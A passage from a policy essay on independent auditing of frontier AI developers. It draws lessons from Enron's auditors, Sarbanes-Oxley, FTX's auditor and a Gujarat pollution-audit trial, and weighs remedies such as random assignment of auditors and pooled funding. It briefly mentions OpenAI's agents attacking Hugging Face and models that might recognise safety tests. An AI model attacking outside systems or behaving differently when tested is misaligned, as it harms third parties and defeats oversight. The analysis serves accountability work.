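Michael Hsu, who headed the US regulator of national banks until February 2025, is more wary of reusing old frameworks. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he warned banks and their supervisors against treating AI as "close enough" to things they already know how to check. He compared this to how investors and regulators treated all AAA securities as equally safe before 2008. He thinks the standard methods for validating a bank's mathematical models cannot be applied to generative AI, which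 needs its own tests. Hsu was writing about banks that use AI, but an audit opinion on an AI system could similarly mislead readers who assume it is as reliable as one on a company's accounts.

Brown treats missing criteria as the central gap, but says auditors also need guidance on systems whose outputs vary, and people who combine technical knowledge with training in assurance. Even better criteria would leave some gaps in the evidence. Suppose a government decided that the share of conversations in which a model helps with biological weapons must be below one in ten million. The criterion would be clear, but an auditor would still have to find a way to test it on a model that might recognise the test.

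Under ISAE 3000, an auditor without enough evidence can decline to give a conclusion, as in a financial audit. For some claims about frontier models, auditors may have no other honest option for years, so a law that requires AI audits should specify whether a developer may release a model when its auditor cannot reach a conclusion.

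## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who decides what is published

An auditor who declines to give a conclusion may lose the client. In February 2001, partners at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen discussed whether to keep auditing Enron, an energy company in Houston. They were uneasy about its aggressive deals and its finance chief's conflicts of interest. They also noted that fees from Enron might one day reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client, and Enron went bankrupt that December.

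### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An Andersen partner who upset Enron's managers put both sums at risk. Andersen's team also had offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen.

Some of the other work was advice on deals that Andersen would later have to judge as auditor. Enron owned shares in other companies and arranged for several new entities to cover its losses if those shares fell. But the entities' main asset was Enron's own stock, so Enron was largely insuring itself. The arrangement let Enron leave about $1 billion of losses out of its reported earnings, until its own share price fell too and the entities could not pay. An inquiry by Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice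 on deals with entities of this kind. Andersen could not have objected to those deals as auditor without saying that its own advice was wrong.

Enron even influenced which Andersen staff could correct the audit team. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal experts on accounting rules, objected to how Enron accounted for some deals. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work.

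Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had almost no business left.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, and it bars them from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires the auditor and sets the fee. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. An audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance staff worked on its audit for the firm within the past year.

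The company still chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Independent directors have more reason than managers to want a strict auditor, because they represent the shareholders, who lose money when a fraud comes out. This would help less at an AI company, because its directors also answer mainly to shareholders, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

The Act did use pooled money to fund the PCAOB and the board that writes accounting standards. Listed companies pay for both through a levy based on their size, so neither body has to please a particular company to get paid, whereas auditors do.

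Large enough penalties could in theory make up for this. According to the SEC (2024), Prager Metis, an auditor of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, agreed to pay $745,000 without admitting the agency's findings. The firm had stated in two reports that its audits of FTX followed professional standards. The SEC alleged that it had not properly considered whether it had the skills and staff for the job, and that it had failed to understand the risk from FTX's ties to Alameda Research, a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled. The fine was less than 0.01% of the roughly $8 billion that FTX's customers were missing when the exchange collapsed.

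The firm paid another $1.2 million to settle a separate case, according to Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis Settles SEC Charges for Faulty FTX Audits*. In more than 200 engagements, clients had agreed in their contracts to cover some of the firm's losses. An auditor with that protection has less to fear from doing a bad job, so the SEC does not regard it as independent.

Suppose an audit firm can save $200,000 by skimping on an audit and thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $2 million for skimping to lose money on average. Prager Metis also had to hire a consultant to review its procedures and accept limits on taking new clients, which may have hurt the firm more than its $745,000 fine. But an AI law that relied on fines of that size to keep auditors honest would probably fail.

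### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have needed an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

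The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, given how little plants paid. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plant owners said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

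Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random to follow new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
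2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

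Towards the end, the same colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings put the figure at 59 percent. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, at between 75 and 100 percent of it, when only 19 percent were in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

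Under the new rules, the share of readings that were false passes fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the fall was not due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the overall reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits, so plants slightly above them had little reason to clean up, even if their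 auditors were honest.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving pay for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. The changes also support each other, because a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work if plants could choose them.

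Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator chooses. Plants still pay for the audit, but the price is fixed and they can no longer use the payment to reward a favourable report.

### How much of this applies to AI

From 2028, a frontier developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. California's rules for registered AI auditors limit conflicts of interest, but Gujarat's formal rules already included similar safeguards when its auditors were making up readings. The Gujarat trial is therefore a warning against relying on certification alone. It also suggests that lawmakers can get auditors to report more honestly without having to recruit more honest people.

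There are good reasons to doubt that the whole package would work as well for AI. The repeat readings were possible because two people could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Two evaluators could likewise run the same tests on a stored copy of a model, and a regulator could have a fifth of all such tests repeated. But nobody can repeat a judgement about a company's safety culture in this way. Evaluators who were paid more for agreeing with a second evaluator might also leave out an unusual finding that the second was likely to miss.

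The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but only a handful of groups can evaluate a frontier developer. An auditor spent about a day at a plant in each season, whereas METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when auditors need time to learn the client's business.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, and had cut off power or water at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. US regulators have no settled power to punish AI developers in this way. The auditors in Gujarat also invented numbers, which nobody has accused METR or its peers of doing. An AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to soften its wording or leave out a question, and repeating the tests would not reveal that.

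### Evidence from other industries

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) draw lessons for AI from research on audits in fields from car testing to nursing homes, though they describe their survey as selective. Much of this research agrees with the Gujarat trial's findings. For example, drivers who can choose where to have their cars' emissions tested are less likely to return to a garage that fails them, and garages with more to sell to customers pass more cars that should fail.

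The research also supports the Sarbanes-Oxley limits on consulting. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. In one study, however, the prospect of selling more services did not affect the quality of independent experts' reports on companies facing a takeover.

Familiarity with a company can make auditors more lenient even when they aren't selling it anything. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. But inspectors who know a company well also know where to look, and replacing them loses that knowledge. The evidence on changing the partner in charge of a financial audit is mixed. One study found few benefits, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner arrived.

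Other studies examine what auditors get to see. Patients reported that English hospitals were cleaner during periods when inspectors visited. A study of PwC's factory audits found that they missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information auditors saw and the workers they interviewed. PwC kept those audits confidential, so other researchers could not check them.

AI companies have had similar control over voluntary audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for just one of its assessments. Readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the results. Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company picks the auditor, pays for the work and controls its scope. They recommend that a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or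 that a central fund pay for the audit. They also recommend a public register with at least a summary of every audit.

### Who funds AI evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It has never taken money from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding.

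METR accepts free use of the companies' models, for its own research as well as for evaluations. This free access is worth a lot to a group that runs models constantly, and a company could withdraw it. METR says it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove.

Commercial evaluators need paying customers. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly for its work, and justified this by the urgency of the task. In a September blog post, Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Accenture has another interest in Anthropic's success, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help clients adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm with a comparable business relationship would have trouble qualifying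 as a company's independent auditor. Faculty may still do careful work, but its reports on Anthropic should disclose the relationship prominently.

Even an evaluator who takes no money from an AI company needs its permission to examine its systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's register of AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," and she wondered what they were leaving out.

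METR and Redwood Research have described this pressure in their own work. They investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and METR took no payment for it. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that how they drafted, edited and redacted the report was affected by their worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This shows that investigators who refuse a company's money can still want to be invited back, and that only a legal right of access would remove that wish.

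### The fight over editorial control

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon said something similar. According to Reuters, two people familiar with the private talks said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By October 8, Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

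Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

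The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The ban seems reasonable, but having employees watch would discourage staff from speaking freely, much as the factory managers did by screening PwC's interviews.

Existing contracts gave companies a lot of control. One Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but at an AI company the details a competitor would want may also be evidence that a model is dangerous. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

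In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for evaluators. They wanted evaluators to control their findings, disclose conflicts of interest and be protected from retaliation. They also wanted companies to admit several groups of evaluators and give each the same access as their own safety staff. A company gains less by favouring a lenient group if another group sees the same evidence.

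Reuters reported that on October 14 METR called for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. The agreement that Anthropic announced with METR the next day met the most important of these demands, since the company gave up any veto and kept only narrow rights to redact.

Accountants and their clients rarely fight over what to publish, because the standard audit opinion is short, mostly follows a set form and contains few secrets. The evidence behind it stays in the auditor's files, where the PCAOB can inspect it. AI evaluators could write their reports in two parts. The first would be a page that gave their conclusions and listed what they had not seen, and the company would have no say over it. The second would be a longer account of the evidence. The company could ask for redactions to this part, and an arbitrator with security clearance could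 settle any dispute within a few days. The public would still be unable to check the evidence, but an official inspector could read all of it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Disputes over confidential information also affect what employees will tell an evaluator. When OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, it said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni and Korbak said the reason was their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him, Korbak or outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety out of public view. OpenAI rejected this account and called its work with independent safety groups a core part of its safety effort.

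The public evidence does not settle who is right, and the two accounts may partly agree. An employee who sends an evaluator an internal document might break a confidentiality rule and also help expose a risk. The important question for future audits is whether the company had clearly told its staff what they could share, with whom and how.

Banking law gives employees more protection. A US bank may not fire an employee for telling a federal banking agency about a possible violation of the law. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to a private evaluator. A law that required embedded evaluators could add evaluators to that list. Until then, a company could at least set up a private channel with its evaluators and promise in writing not to punish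 anyone for using it.

### Whether embedded evaluators remain outsiders

Townhall (2026), a conservative American site, repeated a charge from the *New York Post* that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, was a friend and former colleague of Amodei. Christiano was also an early member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The article says that METR's leaders have professional or family ties to Christiano, and that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, have supported groups around METR and invested in Anthropic. METR denies that these ties make it less willing to challenge the company.

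Most of the article is political abuse, and it gives no example of METR changing or suppressing a finding. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in 2026 about the risks of automated research. But an auditor of company accounts must be independent and also appear independent to a reasonable outsider, and some of these ties would raise questions under that test. The field is so small that any evaluator with the necessary skills is likely to have former colleagues at the big developers.

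People who share a company's view of AI may also share its blind spots. An evaluator who worries mainly about models escaping human control, as Anthropic's leaders do, may give less thought to emotional dependence or discrimination. A second evaluator with a different background would help more than asking METR's staff to end their friendships.

Placing auditors inside the company could make the problem worse. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, says that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday night and enjoy it. The employees become almost their friends, which makes them harder to criticise. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators would come to see things as the company does without anyone bribing them.

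Bank supervisors know this danger well. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim's report described a fear of speaking up and too much deference to the banks.

The six METR evaluators at Anthropic are more exposed to the company's influence than bank examiners in one way, because they also work apart from most of their own colleagues to protect Anthropic's secrets. METR could give them a supervisor who has access to the same material but works elsewhere and does not socialise with Anthropic's staff. The supervisor could ask why a finding that was worrying in their notes became mild in the draft.

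### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would cost or leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies could not reward lenient auditors with more work | Needs several qualified auditors, and new ones must learn the company |
| A pooled levy | Auditors would not depend on one company's fee | Someone has to divide the money, and companies could still restrict access |
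| A cooling-off period | Auditors could not go straight to a job at a company they had judged | Fewer specialists would take the work |
| Rotation | Friendships and habits would have less time to form | Auditors would leave just as they understood the company |
| Public auditors | The law could give them access by right | Lower pay and political pressure |

Random assignment has the strongest evidence, though in Gujarat it was tested only together with other reforms. It could work with as few as three or four auditors, because a lenient auditor would get no more work than a strict one. A regulator could partly address Scholl's worry about lost competition by assigning more audits to auditors who find problems that others missed. Assignments lasting three or four years would mean auditors don't have to start over with each audit.

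A levy would be cheap. If developers together spent $300 billion a year on AI, a charge of 0.01% would raise $30 million, enough for six thorough audits at $5 million each. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money in this way, so that AI developers don't shop for auditors as bond sellers shopped for ratings before 2008. But if each developer could still choose its auditor, auditors would compete for the levy money by being lenient, just as they now compete for fees. A levy therefore needs to be combined with random assignment of auditors, or another way of choosing them that developers don't control.

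*Outsider Oversight* offers no evidence on cooling-off periods, but US law requires them for senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. A similar rule would help AI companies by delaying any evaluator who might take one developer's secrets to another. However, AI changes so fast that a year away from the frontier could badly damage a researcher's career. The employer or a levy would probably have to fund the evaluator's salary during the wait.

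Rotating auditors is a weaker remedy. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports, because each new auditor faced the same incentives as the last. Duflo and colleagues report that three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires only a change of partner within the audit firm. For embedded evaluators, who face social pressure more than commercial pressure, replacing two of the six each year would be a reasonable compromise. Four would already know the company after each change, and nobody would stay longer than three years.

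Public auditors would not depend on invitations, but they can still depend on the companies they oversee for funding. Before the 2008 crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could switch regulators by changing its legal status. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the agency in 2007. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the agency's revenue before it failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history. Congress abolished the agency in 2010. If several states set up their own AI supervisors and let developers choose among them, a supervisor that relied on developers' fees could also be tempted to be lenient so that developers would not leave.
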